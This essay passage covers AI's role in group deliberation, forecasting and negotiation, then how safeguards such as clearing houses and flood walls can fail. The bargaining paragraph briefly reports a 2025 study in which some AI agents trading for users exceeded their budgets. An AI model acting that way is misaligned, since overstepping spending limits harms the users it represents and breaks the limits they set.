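AI could also help people make decisions together. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known trial of AI in group deliberation. Their system uses the opinions of a small group to draft a statement the group might endorse. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Such a system could still be useful in a negotiation with thousands of parties because it can work without tiring.

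AI-assisted forecasting has also had promising results. In a trial with 991 participants by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people who could discuss their predictions with an AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker model. Even an assistant designed to give overconfident advice helped. The questions concerned events a few weeks or months away, so the trial doesn't show that AI can help predict an unprecedented catastrophe. Governments that trusted the same forecasts might still find it easier to agree on where a danger begins, which was the main obstacle in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

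Bargaining is riskier to hand over to AI. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents buy and sell on behalf of users in 2025, the stronger models got better deals, and some agents exceeded their budgets. A poor country with a weak model could do badly against a rich one with a strong model. If both sides used the same model, they might share its mistakes. Even a perfect negotiator can't make the parties keep an agreement. Many coordination failures come from cheating and the fear of it, so AI might achieve more by helping inspectors verify agreements than by helping diplomats write them.

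### When the safeguard fails

Every new institution becomes part of the system it is supposed to protect. Kreienkamp and Pegram argue that governments have responded to complex problems by adding layers of coordination, and that this has made crisis management itself more likely to fail. After the 2008 crash, for example, governments tried to stop one bank's failure from spreading to the banks it traded with by requiring many trades to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if either defaults.

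Clearing houses made an ordinary bank failure less dangerous, but they also concentrated risk in a few places. In September 2018 a Norwegian power trader couldn't cover his losses at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. The other members, who had nothing to do with his trades, lost €107 million from their shared emergency fund. They refilled it within days and the market survived. A default by several large banks at once would be a much harder test, and every major bank belongs to the same few clearing houses.

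People also adjust to protection. Families build houses behind a flood wall because it keeps out ordinary floods, so more of them are in danger when an extraordinary one comes over the top. Governments might similarly keep smaller reserves if they had a reliable forecasting system. An assessment of any safeguard should therefore consider what would happen if it failed. Nobody would go hungry if a grain reserve burned down in a normal year, but if a world police force collapsed after decades of keeping easily made weapons out of people's hands, national governments might have lost the ability to do it themselves.
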